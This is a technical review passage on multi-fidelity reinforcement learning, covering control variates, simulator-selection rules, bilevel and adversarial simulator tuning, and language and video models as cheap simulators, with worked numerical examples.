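When Liu and colleagues compared scores from the real and simulated runs step by step, the correlation was only about 0.17. This was partly because the real arm usually grasped the cube later than the simulated one, so the same event appeared at different steps. When they compared total scores for each episode instead, the correlation was about 0.6.

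A two-step example shows why the timing matters. Suppose the expensive scores are A and then B, the cheap scores are B and then A, and A and B are independent. The step-by-step correlation is zero, but the totals are always equal. However, using totals gives only 4 pairs per update for estimating c, compared with 240 pairs of steps. The method therefore combines evidence from up to four recent updates to determine whether to apply the correction.

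A correlation of 0.6 makes four episodes worth about six, which seems a small advantage for such a large gain in success. The correction's bias may also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. MFPG-PPO began to pull ahead only after about 30 updates, or 120 real episodes, so the illustrative budget of 86 episodes would have run out before then.

### Choosing which simulator to run next

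MFPG uses data from both simulators at every update. An older approach trains in one simulator at a time, and the main decision is when to switch. Cutler, Walsh and How introduced this form of multi-fidelity reinforcement learning in 2014. Their agent uses the least accurate simulator that can still provide useful information, and when it switches, it keeps its value estimates as a starting guess. On a remote-controlled car, the approach found near-optimal policies with fewer real-world samples than learning without simulators.

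Sifaou and Simeone put a number on "useful information". They begin with a fixed set of recordings from the true environment and train several policies, each on a different random half of the data. They then assign each policy a probability of being the best one. Before each round, they estimate how much a new batch from simulator k would reduce the uncertainty about which policy is best. This expected reduction is the information gain I_k. With λ_k as the simulator's cost and Γ as the remaining budget, the rule is

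$$\text{choose the } k \text{ with the largest } \frac{I_k}{\lambda_k},\quad\text{unless that ratio is below } \frac{1}{\sqrt{\Gamma}}$$

If the ratio is below the threshold, the rule selects the most accurate simulator. Suppose a cheap batch uses 1 unit of budget and has an expected information gain of 0.05, while an accurate batch uses 10 units and has an expected gain of 0.3, so the ratios are 0.05 and 0.03. With 10,000 units left, the threshold is 0.01 and the rule selects the cheap simulator. The threshold rises to 0.1 when only 100 units remain, and the rule then selects the accurate one. Later rounds therefore tend to use the accurate simulator, where errors do less harm.

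Sifaou and Simeone tested the rule on the simulated cheetah, with three cheaper simulators in which gravity was 1.25, 2 and 2.75 times the normal value. The rule earned higher returns than always using the cheapest simulator or always using the most accurate one. It also beat a fixed schedule that split the budget equally among the simulators and moved from the least accurate to the most accurate, although that schedule did nearly as well when the budget was large. A simple schedule may therefore be good enough unless the budget is small, but the evidence covers only one task.

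One weakness of the rule is that it judges policies by their training loss on the new data, which is not the same as their return. Another is that its decisions depend on the unit of cost. Measuring the example in cents instead of dollars divides the ratio by 100 but the threshold by only 10, so with 10,000 dollars left the rule would switch to the accurate simulator. Sifaou and Simeone prove that the average loss from imperfect choices shrinks to zero as the budget grows, but they assume that extra data from cheaper simulators never makes the result worse. Cheap data did make results worse in the first MFPG experiments, on another version of the cheetah task.

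A program can also learn when to run the expensive simulator. *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) does this for engineering problems where the goal is to find the best simulator settings. A neural network imitates the simulator and supplies gradients for the search, while a learned policy decides when to run the simulator to get new data for the network. On new problems similar to those used for training, the method needed up to about 90% fewer simulator calls than standard alternatives. This figure doesn't count the calls used to train the policy, so the approach suits teams that solve many similar problems.

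These rules determine which simulator the next batch comes from, but an update from a cheap simulator is still biased unless the training method corrects it. A training method could use a selection rule to set the number of runs in each simulator and a control variate to combine their results.

### Pooling the data or penalising mismatches

The simplest way to combine two simulators is to pool their data. Liu and colleagues tested a version that weights every step equally, whichever simulator it came from. With 64 expensive simulators and 4,160 cheap ones, the expensive data gets only 1.5% of the total weight. The policy therefore learns mostly from the cheap simulator, including its errors.

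Other methods train on cheap data but adjust its rewards. DARC trains two classifiers to tell which simulator a step came from. One sees the state, the action and the next state, and the other sees only the state and the action. The difference between their outputs estimates how much more likely the step's outcome is in the expensive simulator, and DARC adds a multiple of this to the cheap reward:

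$$\tilde r=\hat r+\eta\,\log\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{\hat P(s'\mid s,a)}$$

If an outcome is half as likely in the expensive simulator as in the cheap one, the correction is −0.69η. The policy therefore learns to avoid places where the cheap simulator overestimates how likely an outcome is.

PAR learns from expensive data to predict the next state, using a compressed representation of each state. It then applies this prediction to each step in the cheap simulator and subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows with the prediction error. MOPO uses a similar penalty, but bases it on a model's uncertainty in its own predictions rather than on a measured disagreement with expensive data.

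Pooling and penalties can do better than a control variate when the cheap simulator is good. Pooling and DARC had some of the largest gains on the four-legged robot, where policies trained only in the cheap simulator worked well in the expensive one. On the humanoid, where such policies transferred poorly, each method was either worse than PPO trained only on expensive data or not distinguishably better.

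The reason is a trade-off between bias and noise, which is easiest to see when estimating a policy's value. Suppose there are 4 expensive runs and 400 cheap ones, with a standard deviation of 20 points in both simulators and a correlation of 0.9. A control variate has a typical error of about 4.5 points and no bias. Pooling all the runs has a typical random error of 1 point, plus almost the full bias of the cheap simulator. Pooling is therefore more accurate if the bias is below about 4 points. With 86 expensive runs and 8,600 cheap ones, that threshold falls to about 1 point.

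PAR is the strongest competitor. In the MFPG-PPO tests, it also beat PPO on expensive data alone in 14 of 16 settings and was never distinguishably worse. However, its average return on the hardest task fell after two of the three increases in expensive data. In the earlier tests, it had the highest returns of all the methods on the cheetah at factors from 0.5 to 2, where the cheap data was otherwise harmful. But Liu and colleagues had to tune it separately for each robot. They also adapted PAR and DARC from a different training algorithm, so neither was tested in its original form.

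PAR's penalty may not be the main reason it outperforms pooling. In the MFPG-PPO tests, tuning selected the weakest penalty available. PAR also weights the expensive and cheap data equally in training, so 64 expensive simulators account for half of the objective instead of 1.5%. A team that pools its data could try this weighting before building anything more complicated.

Running a policy trained only in the cheap simulator for a few episodes in the expensive one helps show which approach will work. If the policy does well, pooling or a mismatch penalty will probably use the remaining budget best. If it fails, a control variate is safer, as long as coupled runs show a useful correlation. The size of the physical difference between the simulators is a less reliable guide. For the hopper, cheap data was more useful when the expensive simulator had twice the normal gravity than when it had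 half.

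## Can expensive results reshape the cheap simulator?

A control variate leaves the cheap simulator unchanged, so it has to cancel the simulator's errors again in every update. Results from expensive runs can instead be used to change the simulator so that all later training in it goes better. Refitting the simulator for accuracy can backfire, as it did with Singh's fine-tuned simulators of walking robots. Anand and colleagues' bilevel method optimizes the simulator directly for the real return of the policy trained in it.

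### Two nested problems

Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the cheap simulator, such as a mass, a friction coefficient or a weight in the reward formula. Let φ stand for the policy's weights, J(φ) for the policy's value in the expensive simulator, and Ĵ(φ, θ) for its value in the cheap one. The bilevel method solves

$$\max_\theta\; J\big(\phi^*(\theta)\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \phi^*(\theta)=\arg\max_\phi\,\hat J(\phi,\theta)$$

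The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training in the cheap simulator with θ held fixed. The outer problem, on the left, is to find the θ whose trained policy gets the most reward in the expensive simulator.

A perfect solution only needs the same best action in every state, and Anand and colleagues cite earlier work showing that changing the reward alone can achieve this, even if the dynamics stay wrong. One reward that does so is

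$$\hat r(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

where Q\* gives the optimal values in the expensive simulator. With this reward, Q\* also satisfies the optimality equation of the cheap simulator, so both simulators have the same optimal policy. Anyone who knew Q\* would already have the answer, so the formula only proves that a suitable reward exists. The outer loop has to search for one, and it can only find what θ is able to express.

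### A wrong mass that gives the right thrust

Suppose a 1 kg drone has to hover in a steady downdraft that pushes it down with a force of 2 newtons. If gravity is 10 m/s², the drone needs 12 newtons of thrust. The cheap simulator has no downdraft, and its only adjustable number is the drone's mass, θ. The policy is also a single number, the thrust φ, and the reward is minus the square of the vertical acceleration:

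$$J(\phi)=-(\phi-12)^2\qquad\qquad \hat J(\phi,\theta)=-\left(\frac{\phi}{\theta}-10\right)^2$$

Training in the cheap simulator always leads to a thrust of 10θ, so the choice of mass decides the policy:

| How the mass was chosen | Mass in the simulator (kg) | Trained thrust (N) | Real reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing the drone | 1.00 | 10.0 | −4.0 |
| Best prediction of recorded flights | 1.15 | 11.5 | −0.2 |
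| Best real reward | 1.20 | 12.0 | 0 |

The last row gives the right policy even though its mass is wrong. The middle row is a least-squares fit to accelerations recorded at thrusts of 6 and 18 newtons, so it compromises between those two thrusts, although the finished policy uses neither. If the recordings had all come from thrusts near 12 newtons, the same fit would have given 1.2 kg. Part of the benefit of an outer loop may therefore come simply from using data that the current policy produced.

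Changing the reward works too. With the mass left at 1 kg, a reward for accelerating upwards at 2 m/s² in the simulator would also lead to a thrust of 12 newtons.

### How a trained policy responds to its simulator

To improve θ in small steps, the outer loop has to estimate how changing θ would change the trained policy. This could be done by retraining with each parameter slightly altered, but that would take one training run per parameter. Anand and colleagues use the implicit function theorem to calculate the change from a single trained policy.

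When training has converged, the gradient of the simulated return is zero:

$$g(\phi,\theta)=\nabla_\phi \hat J(\phi,\theta)=0$$

A small change dθ makes this gradient non-zero at the old weights. Retraining would then shift the weights by some dφ until the gradient was zero again, so the two effects have to cancel:

$$A\,d\phi+B\,d\theta=0\qquad\text{with}\quad A=\frac{\partial g}{\partial\phi},\quad B=\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}$$

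Solving for dφ gives the policy's sensitivity to the simulator:

$$S=\frac{d\phi}{d\theta}=-A^{-1}B$$

A is the curvature of the simulated return, and B measures how strongly θ changes the gradient. In the drone example with a mass of 1 kg, A = −2 and B = 20, so S = 10. An extra 0.1 kg in the simulator adds 1 newton to the trained thrust.

The chain rule then gives the outer gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J=S^\top\,\nabla_\phi J$$

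Only ∇_φJ requires expensive runs. It is the same policy gradient that REINFORCE would estimate from those runs. At a thrust of 10 newtons, the slope of the drone's real return is 4, so the outer gradient is 10 × 4 = 40. With a learning rate of 0.005, one update raises the mass from 1 kg to 1.2 kg.

One round of the method has four steps:

1. Train the policy in the cheap simulator for a set number of updates.
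2. Run it there again and use those runs to estimate A and B.
3. Run it in the expensive simulator and estimate ∇_φJ.
4. Update θ along the outer gradient.

Estimating A and B takes care because changing θ alters both the states the policy visits and the rewards it collects. For each simulated run, the method keeps a running total of the derivative of the run's log-probability with respect to θ. The cheap simulator therefore has to supply derivatives of its transition probabilities. A neural-network world model can do this, but many older engineering codes can't.

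Earlier methods differentiated the optimal values instead, so they only worked for policies computed directly from those values. The newer derivation applies to any policy network trained with policy gradient methods, including PPO.

### Smoothness, speed and a large matrix

The derivation assumes that the trained policy changes smoothly with θ. Suppose the cheap simulator assigns a value of 10 to one button and 2 to another, but the second is actually better. The trained policy always presses the first button. Raising the second button's value from 2 to 3 doesn't change the policy, so the sensitivity is zero and the outer loop gets no signal, even though raising it to 11 would correct the policy. Policies that stay partly random respond more gradually, which is one reason to include a bonus for randomness in the inner training.

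The matrix A must also be invertible. In a large network, many settings of the weights produce the same policy, and the simulated return can be almost flat in some directions. If the curvature in the drone example were −0.02 instead of −2, and B stayed the same, S would be 1,000 instead of 10, and a small error in B would cause a large error in the mass. Anand and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend small steps, monitoring how close A is to singular, and damping, which means adjusting A's diagonal. Their formula adds a positive number to the diagonal, but it should subtract one. The curvature is negative at a maximum, so adding a positive number moves −2 closer to zero and makes the problem worse.

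Retraining the policy to convergence after every change in θ would be slow. The convergence proof shows that this isn't necessary if the critic and its derivatives adapt fastest, the policy more slowly, and the simulator slowest. For example, the step sizes at update k could be 1/k^0.6, 1/k^0.85 and 1/k, respectively. By the 10,000th update these are about 0.004, 0.0004 and 0.0001, so the simulator changes little while the policy adapts to it.

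A partly trained policy still adds error to the outer gradient, and this matters most near the best θ, where the true gradient is small. Anand and colleagues argue that θ also moves very little there, so a few policy updates are enough to keep up. Their proof has a gap because one inequality treats a step size as smaller than a constant times its own square, which is false once the steps are small. The gap closes if the speeds are required to separate somewhat faster, as they do in the example above.

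The size of A is a practical obstacle. For a policy with a million weights, A would have a trillion entries. The outer gradient doesn't require the whole sensitivity matrix, however. It is enough to solve one set of linear equations for a vector λ and then multiply:

$$A^\top\lambda=\nabla_\phi J\qquad\qquad \nabla_\theta J=-B^\top\lambda$$

In the drone example, −2λ = 4 gives λ = −2, and −20 × −2 is again 40. An iterative solver only needs products of Aᵀ with vectors, which automatic differentiation can compute without building the matrix. For policies with more than 20 weights, this was more than 100 times faster in a timing test than building the sensitivity matrix. The networks tested were tiny, and the timing excludes the rollouts.

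### Three small demonstrations

Anand and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks and say that the experiments only illustrate the framework. In every task, a second simulation with different parameters stood in for the real world.

The first task has three states and two actions, and the outer loop adjusts 6 rewards and the 18 numbers that set the transition probabilities. The second is a one-dimensional linear system with random noise and four adjustable numbers. In both tasks, an exact method replaced reinforcement learning for solving the inner problem, so they test the sensitivity formula rather than the full training loop. Real returns converged over five random starting simulators in each task.

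Even this is a loose test in the three-state task. The researchers softened the exact solution into a policy that sometimes picks the worse action. Shifting probability to the better action would still raise the simulated return, so the gradient there isn't zero, although the theorem requires it to be.

The third task uses PPO to stabilise a simulated quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane. The quadcopter's true mass is 0.033 kg, but the cheap simulator started with half that, and a policy trained in it made the quadcopter settle in the wrong place in the "real" simulator. The bilevel method made 20 PPO updates between changes to the cheap simulator. It closed the performance gap, although the simulator's mass settled at a wrong value, as in the drone example. To save computation, this experiment left out the second-derivative term in the formula for A, so nobody has yet shown the full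 formula working with PPO.

The demonstrations also used a lot of real data for such small problems. Each change to the simulator took 1,000 real steps in the three-state task and 4,000 in the linear one. The illustrative budget of 8,640 expensive steps would cover eight changes in the first case and two in the second.

### Why not fine-tune the policy directly?

The outer loop's estimate of ∇_φJ could be used to update the policy directly, without a sensitivity calculation. In the quadcopter task, fine-tuning the policy on real data also reduced the gap. What does adjusting the simulator add?

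If the outer loop takes a step of size η and the policy then retrains, the policy's weights change by approximately

$$\Delta\phi\approx\eta\,S\,S^\top\,\nabla_\phi J$$

Direct fine-tuning would change the policy's weights by η∇_φJ. The bilevel update is therefore a restricted form of fine-tuning, which moves the policy only in directions that some change to the simulator could produce. The quadcopter's policy network has about 4,700 weights, while its simulator has ten adjustable numbers. The restriction therefore removes nearly all the directions in which noise could push the policy, but it also rules out any improvement that adjusting those ten numbers can't produce.

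This is Anand and colleagues' main reply. They argue that adjusting a few physically meaningful parameters can be more efficient and stable than adjusting a large network. They add that a corrected simulator can be used for further training with any technique that works in simulation, and that the corrected values show which features of the environment matter for decisions. The argument is reasonable, but the experiments don't measure how much real data the restriction saves.

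Noise remains a serious problem even with one parameter. Suppose the drone's policy varies its thrust around 10 newtons with a standard deviation of 0.5, since policy gradient methods need some variation to learn from. Even if the environment has no randomness and the team subtracts the average return to reduce noise, an estimate of the slope from one episode has a standard deviation of about 5.9, while the slope itself is 4. If the team divides 80 of its 86 episodes evenly among eight updates, the typical error in each estimate is about 1.9, nearly half the slope. As the mass approaches 1.2 kg, the slope shrinks to zero, but the standard deviation per episode falls only to about 1.6.

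The control variate from MFPG could reduce this noise, since ∇_φJ is an ordinary policy gradient. It would be simpler here because the average cheap gradient is known to be zero once the inner training has converged. The bilevel experiments didn't try this.

A team tuning only one or two parameters may not need gradients. It could train a policy at each of ten masses in the cheap simulator and compare the ten policies in the expensive one. This approach works with simulators that supply no derivatives and, unlike the bilevel method, can't get stuck at a local optimum. Gradients become more useful as the number of parameters grows, because trying every combination becomes impractical.

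### Many right answers, and answers that don't transfer

Often, many simulator settings give the same real return. If the drone's simulator can change both the mass θ and the rewarded upward acceleration c, then every pair with θ(10 + c) = 12 gives the right thrust. A mass of 1.2 kg with no extra acceleration works, and so does 0.8 kg with an extra 5 m/s². The outer gradient can't be used to choose between these pairs because their real returns are equal.

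Among the settings that give the best real return, Anand and colleagues propose choosing the one that predicts the real data best. They do this by adding a small penalty for prediction error to the outer update, so that accuracy breaks ties but doesn't compete with performance. The setting chosen this way depends on the data, though. Recordings of hovering would favour 1.2 kg, because that simulator correctly predicts no acceleration at 12 newtons.

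A simulator with the wrong mass can also harm the next policy trained in it. Suppose the drone must now accelerate upwards at x m/s². The true thrust is 12 + x, the tuned simulator gives 12 + 1.2x, and the original simulator gives 10 + x. The tuned simulator is more accurate below 10 m/s² but less accurate above it, because its error from the wrong mass is 0.2x, while the original's error from the missing downdraft stays at 2.

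The bilevel paper doesn't test a tuned simulator on a second task. It suggests searching only near the parameters that an ordinary fit gives, which would limit this kind of damage but might also exclude the best setting for the first task. A team that expects to train many different policies needs a simulator that is accurate for all of them.

### A game against the most misleading policy

Dann and colleagues aim for that kind of simulator. They choose the dynamics P̂ that minimise the largest value gap over all policies of interest:

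$$\min_{\hat P}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\big|$$

In this two-player game, one player looks for a policy whose value the simulator gets badly wrong, and the other changes the simulator to reduce that error. The objective counts underestimates as well as overestimates, so it also helps keep the simulator from undervaluing good policies.

Searching all policies for the largest gap is impractical, so they replace the gap with an upper limit that ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise. Let V̂_π(s) be the policy's expected return from state s in the cheap simulator. If both simulators have the same rewards, the value gap is exactly

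$$J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[\hat V_\pi(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}\big[\hat V_\pi(s')\big]\Big)\right]$$

where the outer average is over runs in the expensive simulator. At each step, the difference in brackets shows how wrong the cheap simulator is about the value of what comes next.

Now let e(s, a) be the Wasserstein distance between the two predictions of the next state, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one prediction into the other. If V̂_π changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, each difference is at most L·e(s, a). Therefore

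$$\big|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\big|\;\le\;\gamma L\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,e(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The expectation on the right is the return of π in a task where the reward is the simulator's one-step error. Dann and colleagues call this task the Error-MDP. It uses the true dynamics, and any standard algorithm can search for the policy with the highest return. If the error averages 0.1 per step over an effective horizon of 100, the return is 10, and with L = 0.5 the value gap is at most about 5.

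To estimate e(s, a), the method trains a critic of a different kind from PPO's. This critic gives a score to each possible next state, and training raises the scores of real next states relative to simulated ones. A limit on how steeply the scores can change makes the average difference an estimate of the Wasserstein distance. The cycle then runs as follows:

1. Run an error-seeking policy in the expensive simulator and record the transitions.
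2. Train the critic to separate real next states from simulated ones.
3. Update the cheap simulator to shrink the difference that the critic finds.
4. Train the error-seeking policy with that difference as its reward.

The paper calls this reduction a duality but proves only an upper bound, so the policy that collects the most error need not be the one whose value is most wrong. In the paper's example of a television playing static, a simulator that omits the static has a large one-step error wherever the television is visible, even though its policy values are correct. An error-seeking policy would keep the television in view, and the method would use expensive runs to learn the static. Using the difference in V̂_π as the reward would avoid this, but that difference depends on the policy, so it doesn't define an ordinary reinforcement-learning task.

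### Results for the adversarial simulator

In a simple navigation task, an agent has to cross a wall through a narrow gap where a strong wind blows it downwards. The first data came from a random policy and rarely covered the gap. The critic correctly found large errors at the wall and in the wind, and the next rounds sampled there. The final simulator reproduced the wind.

Dann and colleagues then compared prediction errors on five control tasks, including the pendulum described earlier. Where the dynamics change sharply, such as at foot contacts and joint limits, the error of a maximum-likelihood simulator was 1.55 to 2.20 times as large as that of their simulator.

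This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the game. The maximum-likelihood simulator was trained only on initial data chosen to under-represent the sensitive regions, while the adversarial method could collect more data from them. A fair test would give both simulators the same data. On the running cheetah, the error fell by a factor of 1.74 in the sensitive regions and 1.73 overall, so the improvement on that task wasn't specific to the sensitive regions.

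The training was also sensitive to how heavily it weighted the newly sampled points. On the hopping robot, the error in sensitive regions was 0.077 when each point's weight was capped at 3 times normal and 0.119 when the cap was 10 times, compared with 0.140 for the maximum-likelihood simulator. The proof of convergence assumes that the game is convex, which isn't generally true for neural-network weights, so these experiments are better evidence of stability than the proof is.

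A more demanding test was to train new policies entirely inside the finished simulators. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, swinging up a pendulum and reaching for a target with an arm. Policies trained in the adversarial simulator came close to the best real return on all four tasks, while those trained in the baseline simulator failed on all but the balancing task. The baseline's data came from a policy that maximised reward, so here too the simulators differed in both data and training objective. The result still shows that seeking out errors can produce a simulator good enough to train in without an uncertainty penalty.

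Each simulator learned from a million steps in the real environment. At 10 seconds per step, collecting that many steps from the accurate simulator would take 116 days. The approach makes most sense when many policies will share the same learned simulator, since the initial data only has to be collected once.

### Adapting a simulator to fixed data

Sometimes the expensive runs are over and a team has only the recordings. Nothing can then show whether a change to the simulator has improved the policy's real return. Chen, Venugopal and Schneider (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that changing a world model to raise the simulated return can pull it away from the true dynamics and mislead the policy. They change it in the opposite direction, to make the policy's return as low as the data allow:

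$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\hat P\in\,\mathcal U}\;\hat J(\pi,\hat P)$$

The set 𝒰 contains every model whose predictions are close to those of the best-fitting model, meaning that the KL divergence between them, averaged over the recorded states and actions, is at most ε. In this method, P̂ predicts rewards as well as next states.

Suppose a required thrust of 12 newtons best fits the drone's recordings, but anything between 11 and 15 is still possible. Ordinary training would choose 12, which could be 3 newtons too low, while the worst-case method would choose 13, which is off by at most 2. If the true value is 12, the worst-case method performs slightly worse than ordinary training.

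An earlier method, RAMBO, alternates between improving the policy and making the model less favorable to it, treating one as fixed while updating the other. Chen and colleagues instead treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (the policy) chooses first, taking into account the response of a follower (the model). The policy's gradient gets an extra term for how the worst-case model would change in response to the policy, calculated with an inverse matrix much like the one in the bilevel method. But the model has to adapt fastest and the policy slowest, the reverse of that method.

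It isn't clear how much this term contributes. It is zero once the model reaches the exact worst case in 𝒰, because 𝒰 doesn't depend on the policy and a small response by the model within 𝒰 no longer changes the return to first order. The term can therefore help only while the model is still moving toward that worst case. Chen and colleagues report state-of-the-art performance on twelve simulated robot tasks with added noise and three tasks in controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor.

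### How much expensive data do the proofs require?

The convergence proof for the bilevel method applies only as the number of updates goes to infinity, so it doesn't show how many runs of the accurate simulator are needed. The standard guarantee for noisy gradient ascent on a smooth function with many local optima gives a rough idea of how that number grows. Under that guarantee, halving the remaining gradient takes about 16 times as many samples, even if the sensitivities are exact.

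For the adversarial game, Dann and colleagues argue that the value gap of a maximum-likelihood simulator may shrink only with the fourth root of the number of training rounds, so halving the gap would take 16 times as many rounds. With their own objective, they aim for the square root, which would take four times as many. Neither rate includes any error that remains because the simulator can't represent the true dynamics.

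The offline method has an explicit limit on how much worse its policy can be than the best one. If the true environment lies in 𝒰 and the amount of data is unlimited, the loss is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{C}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{4\varepsilon}$$

where C measures how poorly the recordings cover the places that the best policy visits. With good coverage (C = 1), γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this limit is 2,000, although no policy can earn more than 100. It excludes no possible loss unless ε is below 0.000025. A finite dataset adds another term, which shrinks only with the fourth root of its size.

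Chen and colleagues also derive how large ε must be for 𝒰 to contain the true environment with high probability. For continuous states, their result assumes that the data contain many samples of each recorded state and action. A robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so in practice someone has to choose ε by judgement or by testing the policy.

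## What changes when the cheap simulator is a language or video model?

Most of the simulators described so far predict numbers, such as positions, forces or waiting times. A language model can instead predict what will happen when a program runs, and a video model can generate what a robot's camera would see next. Both have been trained on a broad range of data, so a team can use them where nobody has written a simulator. But their errors differ in kind from those of earlier simulators, and some of the corrections that work for a physics simulator are harder to apply to them.

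### A language model in place of the sandbox

A research agent is a language model that runs its own experiments by writing code, executing it, reading the result and trying again. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar et al., 2026) trains such agents on competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. The reward is the percentile that the agent's submission would reach on the competition's leaderboard, scaled from 0 to 1.

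Each policy update uses eight trajectories for each of eight tasks, with up to four attempts per trajectory, so one update may need as many as 256 program runs. Each run has its own isolated sandbox with a GPU and a 20-minute time limit. Writing the programs takes far less computation because one GPU can generate many of them at once.

The method replaces most of these runs with predictions from a world model, which is a second copy of the language model that the agent started from, with no further training. The world model reads the task, a description of the data files and the agent's code, then makes eight separate checks. One looks for columns that don't exist in the data, another estimates whether the program will finish in time, and another rates the quality of the solution. A predicted failure caps the score, and otherwise the quality rating determines it. The world model also writes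 the error message the sandbox would have printed, so the agent can correct its code on the next attempt. In one example, the agent typed a variable's name in place of the data folder's location, and the world model correctly predicted a file-not-found error.

The estimated scores enter the update through group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several solutions to the same task. If r̂_i is the estimated score of trajectory τ_i and there are n trajectories in the group, the policy's weights move along

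$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\hat r_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat r_j\Big)\nabla\log\pi(\tau_i)$$

This makes solutions with above-average scores more likely. Subtracting the average also removes any error that the whole group shares, so if the world model overrates every solution to a task by 0.2, the update stays the same. Errors do harm when they are larger for some solutions than others.

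### Correcting the predicted scores

Yang and colleagues look for these errors by executing about 10% of the groups for real and comparing the real scores with the estimated ones. They write the estimated score as r̂ = r + b + ξ, where r is the real score, b is a systematic bias and ξ is random noise. They prove that if the bias isn't corrected, the policy can remain below the best achievable score even with more training. The proof assumes that the policy can't get stuck at a poor local optimum.

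The first correction uses isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function that converts estimated scores into real ones. Suppose three solutions have estimated scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and real scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The last two real scores are in the wrong order, so the function replaces both with their average, giving fitted values of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25. The method first fits the function after 200 pairs of scores and refits it after every 64 new pairs. The illustrative budget of 86 episodes would run out before the first fit.

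Applying a function that never decreases to the world model's scores can turn a wrong ranking into a tie, but can't reverse it. If the model always misses a certain kind of bug, programs with that bug will still score at least as high as sound programs that it rated lower. The convergence proof avoids this problem by assuming that the bias depends only on a solution's real score, so two equally good solutions get the same estimate on average. This assumption excludes models that consistently miss one kind of mistake.

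The second correction gives more weight to the groups with real scores:

$$\hat g=\frac{w\,g_{\text{real}}+g_{\text{pred}}}{w\,n_{\text{real}}+n_{\text{pred}}}\qquad\qquad w=1+\frac{\hat\eta^2}{\hat\eta_0^2}$$

Here g_real and g_pred are the summed gradients from the two kinds of group, and n_real and n_pred are the number of groups of each kind. η̂² is the current mean squared gap between corrected and real scores, and η̂₀² is its value at the end of a warm-up period. The weight w is therefore 2 when the warm-up ends and rises if the predictions get worse.

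Yang and colleagues describe this as a fallback towards ordinary training on real execution. But they cap w at 4 for stability, so with one real group in eight, the real scores supply at most 4/11 (36%) of the total weight. Even if the world model failed badly, its predictions would make up most of the update.

Neither correction applies to the predicted error messages. A false message can make the agent look for a bug that doesn't exist, so its later attempts will differ from those it would have made in the sandbox. The proof doesn't cover this error in the dynamics, because the proof treats real and predicted groups as estimates of the same gradient.

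### Results against real execution

Yang and colleagues trained agents with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters on 45 competitions and tested them on 14 other competitions and 60 tasks from DSBench, a data-science benchmark. The scores below are average leaderboard percentiles, with the smaller agent's result first in each cell.

| Scores used in training | GPU-hours | Held-out competitions | DSBench |
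|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 7.3 / 9.6 | 17.1 / 23.9 |
| Real only | 883 / 1,174 | 15.2 / 18.8 | 25.7 / 31.2 |
| Predicted only | 269 / 330 | 12.9 / 16.1 | 23.1 / 28.0 |
| Both, uncorrected | – | 13.5 / 16.8 | 25.3 / 29.5 |
| Both, corrected | 286 / 349 | 16.4 / 21.6 | 28.8 / 32.8 |

Predictions alone gave most of the improvement. The corrected method used less than a third of the computation for the smaller agent and slightly less for the larger one. Adding real scores without the corrections helped only a little. Most of the further gain came from the fitted function, which added 2.2 to 2.8 points on its own, compared with 0.9 to 1.7 for the weighting.

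It is unclear why a partly predicted reward should beat the real one. For the same number of groups, real scores have less noise and no bias, and the convergence proof guarantees at best the same final policy. The lead of one to three points may be due to chance, since each result averages eight attempts per task, which doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the agents were retrained. A cautious reading is that the method matched real execution with about a third of the computation.

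The reported savings also depend on how the sandboxes were scheduled. For the smaller agent, executing every group took over 600 more GPU-hours than using predictions alone. A tenth of that would be about 60 hours, but the corrected method added only 17. The few real runs may have overlapped with other work, in which case a team with a different setup could save less.

### Training robots inside generated video

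A video model can replace more of the environment than a score predictor can, because it generates the observations that a policy acts on. *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for world models in robotics, compared seven video models as training environments. The policy sends a short sequence of actions, the video model generates the next images, and a separate model scores them.

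They used two tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, a physics simulator of a two-armed robot: pressing a bell and repositioning a bottle. The policy was π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into robot movements. It first learned from 1,000 expert demonstrations, then trained with GRPO inside each video model. Three kinds of reward were available:

- A learned reward came from a small network trained on 3,000 simulator trajectories, the same ones used to adapt the video models.
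- A vision-language reward came from Qwen3.5-9B, a general model that judged a sequence of images without any training on the task.
- A similarity reward measured how closely the generated image resembled a picture of the completed task.

Seven video models, two tasks and three rewards made 42 training runs. Every trained policy then ran in RoboTwin, whose own success test gave these percentages:

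| Training | Bell, average of seven models | Bell, best model | Bottle, average of seven models | Bottle, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 63.2 | 75.0 | 62.8 | 70.7 |
| Vision-language reward | 57.6 | 69.4 | 60.3 | 65.0 |
| Similarity reward | 60.7 | 72.1 | 60.9 | 66.0 |

Before this training, the policy succeeded 43.8% of the time on the bell and 55.1% on the bottle. Training directly in RoboTwin raised those figures to 87.3% and 78.9%. All 42 runs beat the starting policy, but none matched training in RoboTwin.

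The learned reward did best on average, but the choice of video model usually mattered more than the choice of reward. For example, WoVR was the best model on the bell under all three rewards, and Ctrl-World was the best on the bottle. The reward mattered more in some cases. With a video model called Cosmos-Predict 2.5, success on the bell was 67.4% with the learned reward but only 54.1% with the vision-language one.

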